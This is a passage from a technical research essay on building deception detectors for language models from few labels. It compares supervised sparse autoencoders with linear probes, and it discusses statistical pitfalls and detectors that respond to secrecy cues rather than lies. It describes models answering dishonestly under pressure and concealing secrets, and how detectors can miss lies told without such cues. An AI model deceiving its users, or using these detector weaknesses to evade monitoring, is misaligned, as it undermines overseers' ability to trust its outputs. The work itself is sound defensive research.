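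A larger difficulty in applying these results to language models is that the baselines had to learn everything from a few labelled images or documents, whereas a linear probe uses activations from a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of unlabelled text. The probe therefore already has much of the advantage that these autoencoders provided. It is unclear whether a second round of unsupervised learning, on the activations, adds anything.

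### Reconstruction as a regulariser

Reconstruction can help even when every example is labelled. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* lowered the error on fully labelled MNIST from 0.89% to 0.68%. *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification* (Zhang, Lee and Lee, 2016) similarly improved a 16-layer classifier on ImageNet.

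Le and colleagues tried to explain this. In their linear model, a matrix $F$ turns the input $h$ into a code, $W_p$ predicts the label from the code, and $W_r$ reconstructs the input. The joint loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_p(W_pFh_i,\,y_i)+\ell_r(W_rFh_i,\,h_i)\Big],$$

where $\ell_p$ is the prediction loss and $\ell_r$ the reconstruction loss. They proved that this model has a property called uniform stability.

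Suppose someone replaces one training example with another random one and trains again. The method is $\beta$-uniformly stable if this never changes the loss on any input by more than $\beta$. A method that memorises individual examples would fail this test. If $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, then results cited by Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Target-Embedding Autoencoders for Supervised Representation Learning*, imply that, with probability $1-\delta$, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most an amount of order

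$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The proof starts from the fact that replacing one example in $n$ changes the average loss by an amount of order $1/n$. The squared reconstruction error curves upwards around its minimum, so such a small change can move the best reconstructions only slightly. The predictions use the same code, so they can't move far either.

A penalty on the squared size of the weights gives the same rate. Le and colleagues prefer reconstruction because a weight penalty pulls every weight towards zero, while adding reconstruction helps select among encoders that predict almost equally well. But the theorem does not show that reconstruction needs fewer labels. Jarrett and van der Schaar say its theoretical benefit matches that of a weight penalty, which a regularised linear probe already has. A reviewer of Le and colleagues' paper noted that the bound need not mean better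 performance, and expected reconstruction to introduce more bias than a weight penalty under some conditions.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The theorem requires bounded inputs and weights, and loss functions that don't change too abruptly. Three further assumptions cause more trouble for language models.

One is that the training set contains $b$ representative examples whose weighted sums can reproduce almost any new input. Another is that the reconstruction error on these examples changes in step with the error on the whole training set. If the weighted sums are exact, the theorem simplifies to

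$$\beta\le\frac{2\,a\,r\,\sigma_p(\sigma_p+\sigma_r)}{c}\cdot\frac{b}{n}.$$

The constants $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_r$ limit how fast the two losses can change, $c$ measures the curvature of the reconstruction loss, $r$ limits the size of the weights in the sums, and $a$ comes from the assumption about errors on the representative examples.

The bound shrinks only when the number of labelled examples, $n$, is much larger than the number of representative examples, $b$, so it is almost useless for a small label budget. Fifty labelled prompts that each provide one activation cannot supply the 1,024 independent examples needed to reproduce every vector in a 1,024-dimensional space. If the activations lay close to a 40-dimensional subspace, 40 representative examples might be enough, but $b/n$ would still be 0.8.

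The theorem also assumes that a change to the encoder cannot alter the predictions much without altering the reconstructions. Le and colleagues show that this holds if the code is no wider than the input and the decoder matrix has full rank. SCAR's code has 24,576 latents, but its input activations have only 4,096 dimensions. The decoder matrix therefore maps at least 20,480 dimensions of the code space to zero, and a change in those dimensions could alter a prediction without affecting the reconstruction. Sparsity rules out some of these changes, but the theorem covers only linear codes without sparsity.

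The inequality compares two encoders that share the same prediction weights $W_p$, so it does not measure how much $W_p$ would change with a different set of labels.

### What the experiments found

Le and colleagues compared networks with and without a reconstruction loss on four datasets. The largest gains were on the smallest, 990 recordings of English vowels described by ten numbers each:

| Network | Training accuracy without reconstruction | Training accuracy with reconstruction | Test accuracy without reconstruction | Test accuracy with reconstruction |
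|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.1% | 63.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Sigmoid | 97.6% | 99.4% | 87.0% | 90.7% |
| ReLU | 78.8% | 90.2% | 72.3% | 85.5% |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.4% | 93.2% | 74.9% | 92.5% |

Reconstruction improved the kernel network, which first describes each recording by its similarity to a set of reference points, by almost 18 points on the test set. It also raised the network's training accuracy by 11 points. A regulariser normally makes the training data harder to fit, so some of the benefit probably came from easier optimisation. Logistic regression on activations is already much easier to optimise and has no bad local minima, so a linear probe has less to gain in this way.

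On MNIST, reconstruction added between 0.7 and 2 points. The larger gains on the smallest dataset are consistent with reconstruction helping most when labels are few, but the datasets differ in much more than size. The same reviewer noted that none of the plots varied the number of examples, which is what the theorem is about.

The paper's abstract states that reconstruction never harms performance, but the paper's CIFAR-10 tests include a counterexample. With ReLU units and a narrow code, adding reconstruction made the network perform worse. The gap closed only when the code was about half as wide as the input. Keeping information about the image in a narrow code apparently meant losing information about the class.

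Reconstruction improved accuracy by about 2 points with wider codes, which had up to 10,000 units for images of 1,024 grey pixels. So reconstruction can help even when the code is much wider than the input. But the classifier in these networks uses every unit, so a set of units that is better for reconstruction can also be better for classification. A classifier that uses a single reserved latent benefits only if reconstruction improves that latent.

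### Clusters and narrow codes

Unlabelled data can help only if the distribution of the inputs is related to the labels. Epstein and Meir (2019), in *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders*, assume that inputs form clusters at least a distance $\eta$ apart and that all inputs in a cluster have the same label. Unlabelled data are then enough to find the clusters, and labels are needed only to identify each cluster's class.

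They build on an earlier bound for semi-supervised learning. With $N$ unlabelled inputs in $d$ dimensions and $n$ labels, not knowing the clusters in advance adds an error of order

$$\frac1N+n\left(\frac{(\ln N)^2}{N}\right)^{1/d}.$$

Because the exponent is $1/d$, the second term hardly shrinks as $N$ grows when $d$ is in the hundreds. An autoencoder with a $k$-dimensional code replaces $1/d$ with $1/k$ if the clusters stay separate in the code.

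Good reconstruction helps to ensure this. If two inputs are far apart and each reconstruction is close to its original, the reconstructions must also be far apart, so the codes can't be the same. Let $\mu$ be the average length of the reconstruction error and $C$ the most by which the decoder can stretch a distance. For inputs whose error is below $\mu+\epsilon$, the clusters in the code are at least

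$$\eta'=\frac{\eta-2(\mu+\epsilon)}{C}$$

apart.

Epstein and Meir tested this on MNIST with an autoencoder that compressed 784 pixels to 30 numbers. The clusters remained separate, though the distance between them fell from 3.99 to 1.60. The reconstruction error was too large for the formula to guarantee any separation, so these are measured distances. On photographs of house numbers, where the decoder stretched distances by a factor of up to about 25, the distance between clusters fell from 1.58 to 0.12.

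With 60,000 images, the narrower code lowered the factor with the exponent from 0.992 to 0.813, an improvement of only 1.22 times. With 100 labels, the whole term therefore falls from about 99 to 81, leaving out an unknown constant. Both values are far above 1, the highest possible error rate. Even with the 30-number code, bringing the term below 1 would take more than $10^{60}$ images. The result explains how an autoencoder could help, but does not predict how many labels it saves. Epstein and Meir also train the autoencoder before using any labels, and say that training on both losses at once works better in practice.

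An SAE's code is wider than its input, which makes the exponent in the bound worse. Few latents are active at once, which might allow a better bound, but this bound does not use sparsity. The clustering assumption is also doubtful for deception. Activations might cluster by language or topic, with honest and deceptive replies in the same cluster, and unlabelled data would then not show where the boundary between them lies.

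### The gradient on a reserved latent

Härle and colleagues do not derive how reconstruction affects SCAR's reserved latent, but it follows from their loss. SCAR keeps the 2,048 largest pre-activations and sets any negative ones among them to zero. Let $s=1$ if latent 0 is active after this step and $s=0$ if it is not. With $u_0=w_0^\top h+b_0$ and $d_0$ as the latent's decoder direction, the gradient of the loss for one labelled token is

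$$\nabla_{w_0}\mathcal{L}=\left[\big(\sigma(u_0)-y\big)+s\,\frac{2\,d_0^\top(\hat h-h)}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right]h .$$

The term with $\sigma(u_0)-y$ comes from the classifier loss and is the gradient of logistic regression. The other term comes from the reconstruction loss. Both are multiples of the same activation $h$, so for any one token, reconstruction can change the size or sign of the update to $w_0$ but not the line it lies along. An unlabelled token contributes only the reconstruction term.

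If the latent is inactive on an unlabelled token, $s=0$ and the token does not change $w_0$. Unlabelled text therefore can't directly train the latent to detect lies it misses. It can only adjust how the latent responds to text that already activates it.

The reconstruction part also vanishes when the other latents reconstruct the activation exactly, because $\hat h=h$. It can be small even when the reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose $h$ has length 50, $d_0$ has length 1, and the squared reconstruction error is 1% of the activation's squared length. The error has length 5, so the reconstruction part is at most $2\times5/2500=0.004$ in size. When the predicted probability is 0.5, the classifier part is 0.5 in size, at least 125 times as large.

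Adding unlabelled data does not change this balance when each loss is averaged over its own examples, because even a million extra activations make the reconstruction gradient less noisy but not larger. A developer could raise the weight of the reconstruction loss, but this would also raise its weight for the thousands of other latents, and would not help on tokens where $s=0$.

Reconstruction could matter more late in training. Once the latent fits the labels, the classifier gradient becomes small too. On a positive example with $u_0=5.5$, it is also about 0.004. With fifty labels, many directions fit perfectly, and the reconstruction loss might then determine which one the latent learns. It would favour the direction that best explains what the other latents have missed, which could be, for instance, a feature of the prompts' format rather than the labelled concept.

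Some experiments support the view that a code with enough capacity can satisfy both losses. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations (2026)* trained sparse autoencoders with labels on three language models, giving the classifier loss a weight of 0.02. The autoencoders still explained between 98.9% and 99.8% of the variance. But Stępień and colleagues found that the class loss in ClasSAE, which acts on many latents at once, made reconstruction worse. Neither result shows that reconstruction helped the autoencoders learn more from the same labels.

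### An example with two axes

A small example shows when reconstruction helps to find a concept and when it hides one. Suppose that activations have just two entries, independent of each other and with variances of 100 and 1. A linear autoencoder has one code unit, which reads and writes along a direction at angle $\theta$ to the first axis. Its average squared error is

$$1+99\sin^2\theta .$$

The error is lowest at $\theta=0$, where the unit keeps the first axis and discards the second.

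If the concept is present whenever the first entry is positive, training on unlabelled data has already identified the concept's axis, and a few labels are enough to determine which direction along it means "present". Even if each label is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of five labels will be right 99% of the time.

Reconstruction can save only a few labels here, because a probe also needs few labels to find such a prominent direction. Suppose there are 1,023 minor axes instead of one, each with variance 1. With five labelled examples per class and a threshold of zero, a probe that uses the difference of the class means as its direction would classify about 96% of new activations correctly.

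If the concept lies on the second axis instead, training the autoencoder before the classifier destroys the information about the concept. The code contains only the first entry, so a classifier trained on the code stays at 50% accuracy however many labels there are.

Training with both losses may not solve this. Pointing the unit at 45 degrees between the axes raises the error from 1 to 50.5, yet the sign of the code predicts the concept only 53% of the time, because the first entry still dominates the code. To detect the concept well, the unit must ignore almost all of the first axis. Dividing the squared error by the average squared length of the activations, 101, gives losses on roughly the scale of SCAR's. Switching axes then raises the reconstruction loss by 0.98 and lowers the cross-entropy by at most 0.69, so the classifier loss needs a weight of at least 1.4 for the switch to reduce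 the total loss. Deception probably accounts for little of the variance, which makes it more like the second axis than the first.

A second code unit removes the conflict because the code can now represent both axes. The reserved unit can point in any direction and the reconstruction error will still be zero, since the other unit and the decoder can compensate. Reconstruction therefore doesn't help find the concept, and only the labels determine the reserved unit's direction, as they would for a probe.

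Sparsity can break this tie. Suppose two features lie at right angles, each appears in 1% of activations with strength 1, and they never appear together. If each has its own unit, the L1 penalty is 1 whenever one of them is present. If the units point halfway between the features, both respond with a magnitude of 0.71 and the penalty is 1.41. Training on unlabelled data would therefore favour separate units, and labels would only have to identify which unit represents the concept. However, the sparsity constraint has to be tight enough. A TopK rule that allows two active latents would allow either arrangement, and SCAR allows 2,048 active latents for activations with only 4,096 dimensions.

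### When reconstruction should save labels

A limited code should reduce the number of labels needed when the concept accounts for a large share of the variance, because the autoencoder then has to represent it. The colour autoencoder that learned "red" from 83 labels benefited in a similar way. When a concept contributes little to reconstruction, a tight limit makes the concept harder to learn, and a developer would need either a wider code or a heavily weighted classifier loss.

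Reconstruction should also help when it trains layers that the classifier uses, as it did in the document autoencoders and ladder networks. SCAR's encoder has only one layer, in which every latent has its own weights, so learning to reconstruct the rest of the activation does not improve $w_0$. A shared hidden layer before the latents would let the classifier benefit from reconstruction, but the reserved latent would no longer be a simple direction in the activations. The classifier could instead use many latents, as in ClassifSAE, but then the concept would no longer have a single readable unit. The language model also already provides dozens of shared layers, so an extra one trained on activations may add little.

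The most promising case for language models is a concept that already matches a sparse direction. An SAE can learn that direction without labels, and fine-tuning can then start from it. If the reserved latent is initialized as the existing latent that best matches the concept, labels are needed only to correct it. G-SAE's loss improved a large pretrained SAE in this setting, but with full datasets rather than small ones.

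Most of the reduction in labels needed would then come from the unsupervised training, not from reconstruction during fine-tuning, which would mainly keep the other latents from drifting. Picking the best latent without fine-tuning benefits equally from the unsupervised training, so fine-tuning is only worthwhile if it improves on that latent without overfitting to the few labels. If the SAE has no latent close to the concept, the reserved latent starts in a poor direction and will probably need about as many labels as a linear probe.

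## What tests with small label budgets show

Researchers can find out how many labels a method needs by training it on two examples, then four, and so on up to a thousand, and plotting how well it does on new data. Several groups have drawn such curves for linear probes and for classifiers built on SAE latents.

### SAE probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, using 113 binary classification tasks. Some are easy for a language model, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, and others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They expected SAE latents to help most when training data were scarce or faulty, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to learn a wrong pattern than one that can use any direction.

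Their main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. To build an SAE probe, they ranked the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE by the difference between the class means, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. The baselines were five methods on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They chose from ten settings for each baseline.

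With so many candidates, some SAE probe will beat the baselines by luck if the researcher looks at the test scores first. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who always picks the method with the best validation score, and measured what this person gains from having SAE probes in the collection:

$$\Delta = A\big(p^*_{B\cup S}\big) - A\big(p^*_{B}\big).$$

Here $B$ is the set of baselines, $S$ is the set of SAE probes, $p^*$ is the method in a set with the highest validation score, and $A$ is that method's area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the test set.

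With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in three ways:

- They cut the training set to 20 different sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, in the test set as well as the training set.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Corrupted labels cannot be trusted to pick a method, so here they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe on 128 latents.

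SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any training size, class balance or noise level. The practitioner picked them for up to 40 datasets in some conditions, but they did no better than the baselines they replaced. The result was the same on Llama-3.1-8B, except for a few tasks on which SAE probes did well.

The researchers chose the SAEs and the numbers of latents partly by test score, which slightly favoured the SAE probes, and chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which slightly favoured the baselines. They also left out prompted probing, which Tillman and Mossing found most useful when labels were scarce.

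SAE probes on the last token did beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. In a trial on 60 datasets, taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised the share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines included an attention probe on the raw activations.

A more interesting exception comes from CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent that seems to fire on ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents. That probe agreed with it much more often than logistic regression on the raw activations. This fits the argument that wrong labels cannot distort a latent that already exists. But all three methods were about equally accurate over the whole set, so the single latent must have done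 worse than the others on the sentences whose labels were right.

Better SAEs might change the result. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations whose true features are known. Linear probes on these activations reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. The probes had two million labelled activations, so this gap reflects the quality of the latents, not the number of labels. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

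### Choosing a method with almost no validation data

At the smallest training sizes, there is little data for choosing a probe's settings. With two or three examples, Kantamneni and colleagues chose settings by the score on the training examples themselves. With 4 to 12, they held out two examples at a time. If those two come from different classes, a probe either ranks them correctly or it doesn't, so many probes get a perfect score. With larger sets of up to 128, they split the examples into six parts and held out each in turn.

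Most methods had perfect validation scores at these sizes, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probes. The practitioner therefore picked SAE probes most often when data were scarcest because of the tie-break rule, not because they scored better. The result at small sizes is thus closer to a plain comparison between a default SAE probe and a default baseline, and the average gain was still about zero.

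Chance matches are as much of a problem here as in choosing latents. With three positive and three negative examples held out, a score unrelated to the label ranks all the positives above all the negatives one time in 20. The five baselines have 50 settings between them, and if all 50 produced unrelated scores, two or three would look perfect on average.

The researchers could tell which method was better because every task had at least 100 test examples, and 1,945 on average. A developer with ten labelled replies has no such test set. It is probably better to choose the method and its settings in advance, using results from other tasks, than to choose them based on a handful of examples.

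### A few positives and many negatives

For deception, honest replies are plentiful but confirmed lies are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes under this imbalance in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using 1 to 150 positive examples.

One task was to detect spam in Enron emails using activations from Gemma-2-9B. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that uses neutral questions to establish a model's beliefs and then pressures it to answer falsely. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure, so a false answer was not simply a mistake. They trained linear and attention probes on the raw activations, linear probes on 1,024 SAE latents, and a rule that compares an activation with the two class means. They fixed all settings in advance because someone with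 three positive examples can't spare any for validation.

The table shows how much the five best probes gained, on average, from training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) rather than only as many as there were positives. Recall is the share of positives a probe finds when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUC | Gain in recall |
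|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

The difference of class means gives a rough idea of why this works. With $n_+$ positives, $n_-$ negatives and a spread of $\sigma$ in each direction, the error variance in each direction is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right).$$

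With five positives and five negatives, the variance of the difference between the class means is $0.4\sigma^2$. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about $0.2\sigma^2$, roughly what ten of each would give. Adding any number of negatives therefore reduces the variance no more than doubling the balanced dataset would.

Extra negatives help less on unfamiliar data. Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the spam probes to text messages. With 1–10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50–150 positives, they lowered both. Training on more Enron email helps a probe recognize ordinary Enron email, but that is of limited use on other data.

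They also asked GPT-4o-mini to write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using generated spam to multiply the positives by ten or twenty made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and the probes seem to have learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

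These results are encouraging for anyone with only a few confirmed lies, though spam is an easy concept and the lies in MASK are deliberately provoked. They do not show whether raw activations or SAE latents need fewer positives, because the published averages combine several kinds of probe. Supervised autoencoders could also use the extra negatives. If deception is rare, a developer can label a large sample of ordinary replies "honest" without reading them. With 1,750 replies and a true deception rate of 1%, about 17 of these labels would be wrong.

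### SAEs trained on longer passages

Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to change what the SAE learns from unlabelled text. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on Qwen3.5-9B's activations from the same billion tokens. Two encode each token separately, as SAEs usually do. A third, Mean-Chunk, encodes and reconstructs the average activation of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Cross-Chunk encodes the average of one passage and predicts the average of the next passage in the same document, which favours what the passages have in common, such as their subject. Joint-Chunk both reconstructs the passage's own average and predicts that of the next.

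The researchers then froze the codes and trained a classifier on them to sort scientific papers into eight fields. They used 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256 labelled papers per field, for a total of 8 to 2,048 labels. They drew five random samples at each size and used the same samples for every SAE. For each sample, they subtracted the accuracy of an ordinary SAE, which removed much of the variation caused by which papers were drawn.

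Cross-Chunk had the largest area under the curve of accuracy against number of labels, with the number of labels on a logarithmic scale. Because of how the label budgets were spaced, results with 16 or more papers per field make up 56% of this measure, and the result with one paper per field makes up 6%. The method with the largest area therefore may not be the most accurate with one or two labels.

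A plausible explanation for Cross-Chunk's advantage is that papers were already roughly grouped by field before any labels were used, so a few labels were enough to identify the groups. Wang and colleagues took 2,048 test papers and looked at ten near neighbours of each in a compressed version of the code, made without labels. With Cross-Chunk, 70.6% of the neighbours came from the same field, compared with 66.7% for the ordinary SAE and 12.5% expected by chance. The ordinary SAE still did better on mathematics and economics.

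A paper's field affects its whole text, which suits an SAE that averages over passages, whereas one false sentence in a long reply would mostly disappear from the average. The test compares SAEs only with each other, not with a linear probe on the raw activations. It is therefore evidence that the unsupervised objective matters when labels are few, but not that an SAE is worth using.

### No label curve for supervised autoencoders

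All these curves come from raw activations or from frozen codes that an SAE learned without labels, so they do not measure how a reserved latent behaves when labels are few. No published study appears to have varied the label budget of a supervised autoencoder on language model activations. The document autoencoders of 2008 used 2 to 50 labels per group, but their inputs were word counts. Härle and colleagues varied the layer, the code width and the number of active latents, but used all their labels every time.

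Their steering comparison does include a method that needs few labels. It adds the difference between two class means to the activations, and it used between 20 and 192 samples, while G-SAE trained on whole datasets. The score averages how well the output meets the target and how good the language is:

| Target | Samples for the difference vector | No steering | Difference vector | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
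| Less toxicity | 120 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Shakespearean style | 20 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Both together | 45 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Less private information | 192 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

For toxicity, about a hundred samples worked nearly as well as the full dataset. G-SAE was clearly better on style and private information, but it also had far more labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method. Härle and colleagues list the sample sizes among the settings that worked best for the difference vector, so more samples might not have helped it. Training G-SAE on the same 20 or 192 samples would be more informative.

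A proper test would compare a reserved latent, the best existing latent and a linear probe at budgets of 10, 30, 100 and 300 labelled prompts, using the same prompts for all three. It would also train a version of the reserved latent without the reconstruction loss, to measure what that loss contributes.

### What fifty prompts are worth

Anyone who runs this test has to decide whether to count labels by prompt or by token. If every token takes the label of its prompt, as in SCAR, fifty prompts of 200 tokens give 10,000 labelled tokens. But tokens in the same prompt share a topic, a style and often whole phrases, so their activations are correlated.

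Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If a sample consists of $g$ groups with $m$ members each, and two members of the same group have correlation $\rho$, the average over the sample is as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{g\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent members. With $g=50$, $m=200$ and $\rho=0.5$, the 10,000 tokens are worth about 100. Prompts ten times as long would leave the figure at about 100, while fifty more prompts would double it. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. At 0.1 the tokens would be worth about 480, and at 1 exactly 50.

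Even 100 may be too high, because the fifty prompts are also correlated if someone wrote them from five templates. The formula describes the precision of an average, and more tokens per reply don't add new kinds of deception. If a certain kind makes up 5% of deceptive replies, a sample of 25 deceptive replies has a 28% chance of containing none of it, whatever their length.

### Repetition and memorisation

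Suppose these 10,000 labelled tokens are part of a training run of 10 million. They make up 0.1% of the data, so a batch of 2,048 tokens contains about two of them. If the loss is averaged over the whole batch, the classifier loss has little effect on training. The usual remedy is oversampling. To make labelled tokens a quarter of each batch without lengthening the run, the developer has to show them 2.5 million times, or about 250 times each. On average, this changes the gradient as much as multiplying the weight of the classifier loss by 250, and it adds no new information.

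Repetition does less harm to the reconstruction loss. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on 128 million activations, and varied how many of these were distinct. With 8 million distinct activations, each shown 16 times, the explained variance was within half a percentage point of the best result. With one million, each shown 128 times, the explained variance was 58.0%, compared with 63.9% when every activation was new. An SAE can therefore train on repeated data if enough of the activations are distinct, but even their smallest set was 100 times the size of the 10,000 labelled tokens.

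The classifier loss is more prone to overfitting. If each prompt's tokens are averaged into one point in 4,096 dimensions, a linear rule can fit any set of labels for fifty prompts, just as a linear probe can.

It might seem that the 10,000 separate tokens prevent this. They would if each had its own independent label, because a linear rule in 4,096 dimensions almost never fits random labels on more than about 8,200 independent points. But here all the tokens in a prompt have the same label. Imagine that half of each activation's variance comes from a part shared by the whole prompt, which makes $\rho=0.5$, and that activations spread equally in all directions. Give each prompt a random label $y_p=\pm1$, call its shared part $c_p$, and set

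$$w=\sum_{p=1}^{50} y_p\,c_p .$$

A token's score $w^\top h$ then lies on the correct side of zero by more than six standard deviations, so the rule classifies all 10,000 tokens correctly even though the labels are meaningless. Real activations are spread less evenly, which makes them harder to fit, but a trained rule also fits better than this simple sum.

Perfect accuracy on thousands of labelled tokens is not evidence that the latent has learned the concept. A developer can check for memorisation by shuffling the labels between prompts and training again. Shuffling them between individual tokens would be misleading, because it breaks up the prompt-level groups that make memorisation easy.

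Training keeps increasing the weights after every example is classified correctly, because larger weights always lower the loss a little more. On a positive example, raising the pre-activation from 4 to 8 lowers the cross-entropy from 0.02 to 0.0003. Over 250 repeats, the reserved latent fits the training prompts more and more closely, including any accidental features that set them apart. The difference of class means doesn't have this problem, because repeating every example 250 times doesn't change the means.

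*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) tested models trained directly on text. It fine-tuned two pretrained models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 2,000, 8,000 or 24,000 labelled sentences. Every run had 15,000 updates, so each sentence was used about 960 times with the smallest set and 80 times with the largest. Final training accuracy was above 99.5% in every case. On new sentences, using the largest set instead of the smallest improved accuracy by 12 percentage points for PIXEL, a model that reads text as images, but only modestly for BERT, an ordinary text model. Good pretraining evidently makes up for many missing labels, but training accuracy does not show whether it has done so.

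### Twenty test examples

Some of the labels are also needed for testing. Suppose a detector catches 18 of 20 deceptive replies that it did not see in training. Its measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A detector that misses almost a third of deceptive replies would still catch 18 or more of 20 about one time in forty. With 90 caught out of 100, the interval narrows to about 82% to 95%.

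Comparing two detectors on the same twenty replies is harder still, because only the replies on which they disagree help show which is better. If two equally good detectors disagree on three replies, the same detector will catch all three a quarter of the time by chance. When every disagreement favors the same detector, it takes six to bring this probability below the usual 5% threshold.

Picking the best of several detectors and reporting its score on the same examples tends to overstate its detection rate. If five detectors each have a true detection rate of 80% and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will catch 18 of 20 positive examples on average, so a developer would report a rate of about 90%.

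Cross-validation makes better use of the labels. The developer divides the prompts into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until every prompt has been tested once. All tokens from a prompt must stay in the same part, and so must all prompts from the same template. Otherwise, the test data will include near copies of the training data. This still leaves at most fifty test prompts, all from the same source.

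False alarms are much easier to measure because harmless replies take little effort to collect. A detector with no false alarms on 100 harmless replies could still have a true false-alarm rate of 3%, or 30,000 false alarms in a million conversations. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 harmless replies with no false alarms.

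## Whether the feature is deception or refusal, or something that accompanies it

A detector can do well on held-out examples and still respond to the wrong thing. If every deceptive example in a dataset mentions a secret, the held-out ones do too, so a detector that responds to mentions of secrets will do well on them. The classifier loss does not favor a detector of deception over a detector of secrets, because it depends only on whether the predictions match the labels. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists what earlier lie detectors had picked up on instead of lying: negation, how probable the text was, scenarios that merely involve deception, and style.

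### Forty dialogues and a secrecy instruction

Suppose a developer has twenty deceptive dialogues and twenty honest ones. In every deceptive dialogue, the system prompt tells the model to keep something secret. None of the honest dialogues has such an instruction. Let deception shift the activation by 2 along a direction $v_D$, and let the instruction shift it by 3 along a direction $v_S$ at right angles to the first, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Leaving sampling error aside, the difference of class means is

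$$w = 2\,v_D + 3\,v_S .$$

This probe correctly classifies 96% of new dialogues of the same kind. But it catches only 24% of lies told without a secrecy instruction, and it flags 76% of honest replies given with one. Its AUC for separating those lies from those honest replies is 0.16, far below the 0.5 of a random guess. A probe along $v_D$ alone would be right 84% of the time in every case, but a developer who compared the two on held-out dialogues of the original kind would choose the first probe because it scores higher on them.

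More dialogues of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the same $w$. The developer needs exceptions, meaning lies without the instruction and honest dialogues with it. If a fraction $q$ of each class are exceptions, the weight on $v_S$ falls to $3(1-2q)$. Lies without the instruction score higher than honest replies with it once $4 > 9(1-2q)$, which takes six exceptions among the twenty dialogues in each class. A probe that also corrected for how much secrecy varies within each class would need only two, if that spread were known exactly.

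Choosing an existing SAE latent can also select something that accompanies deception. Suppose an SAE has one latent for secrecy and one for deception, and that the secrecy latent separates the classes by three standard deviations and the deception latent by two. The secrecy latent then ranks first. Twenty examples per class are enough to rule out a chance match, but they don't prevent this error because secrecy does differ between the classes.

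Training a reserved latent doesn't avoid it either, since the reconstruction loss contains no information about which direction the developer meant. Sparsity may even favour the shortcut. Ma and colleagues consider a behaviour that always comes with the same cue but otherwise takes many forms, and write its activation as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g ,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $g$ is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. If each direction has its own latent, an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ pulls every latent towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and switches off those that are smaller than that. With $a=b=1$, $k-1=100$ and $\lambda=0.6$, the cue's latent shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The other latents have a typical size of only 0.1, and their theorem implies that the code keeps at most 0.3% of that part's squared length. A stock secrecy instruction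 is a cue of this sort, while the lies that go with it can vary a great deal. Ma and colleagues offer the model as motivation only, because it describes an idealised code and not how an SAE actually trains.

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied a case close to this example in a real model, Qwen3-4B. They gave the model a secret word along with a remark such as that it "needs to stay hidden", then asked for the word. They counted a reply as deceptive if it did not reveal the word. They looked for the responsible features with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. They started the search from words such as "private" and "confidential", and the two most connected features they found were labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information". This is a plausible account of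 how the model keeps a secret. But their criterion also covers replies such as "I can't share that", which deceive no one. All the prompts asked for concealment, so the experiment cannot show that these features respond to lies told for other reasons.

### Probes for strategic deception

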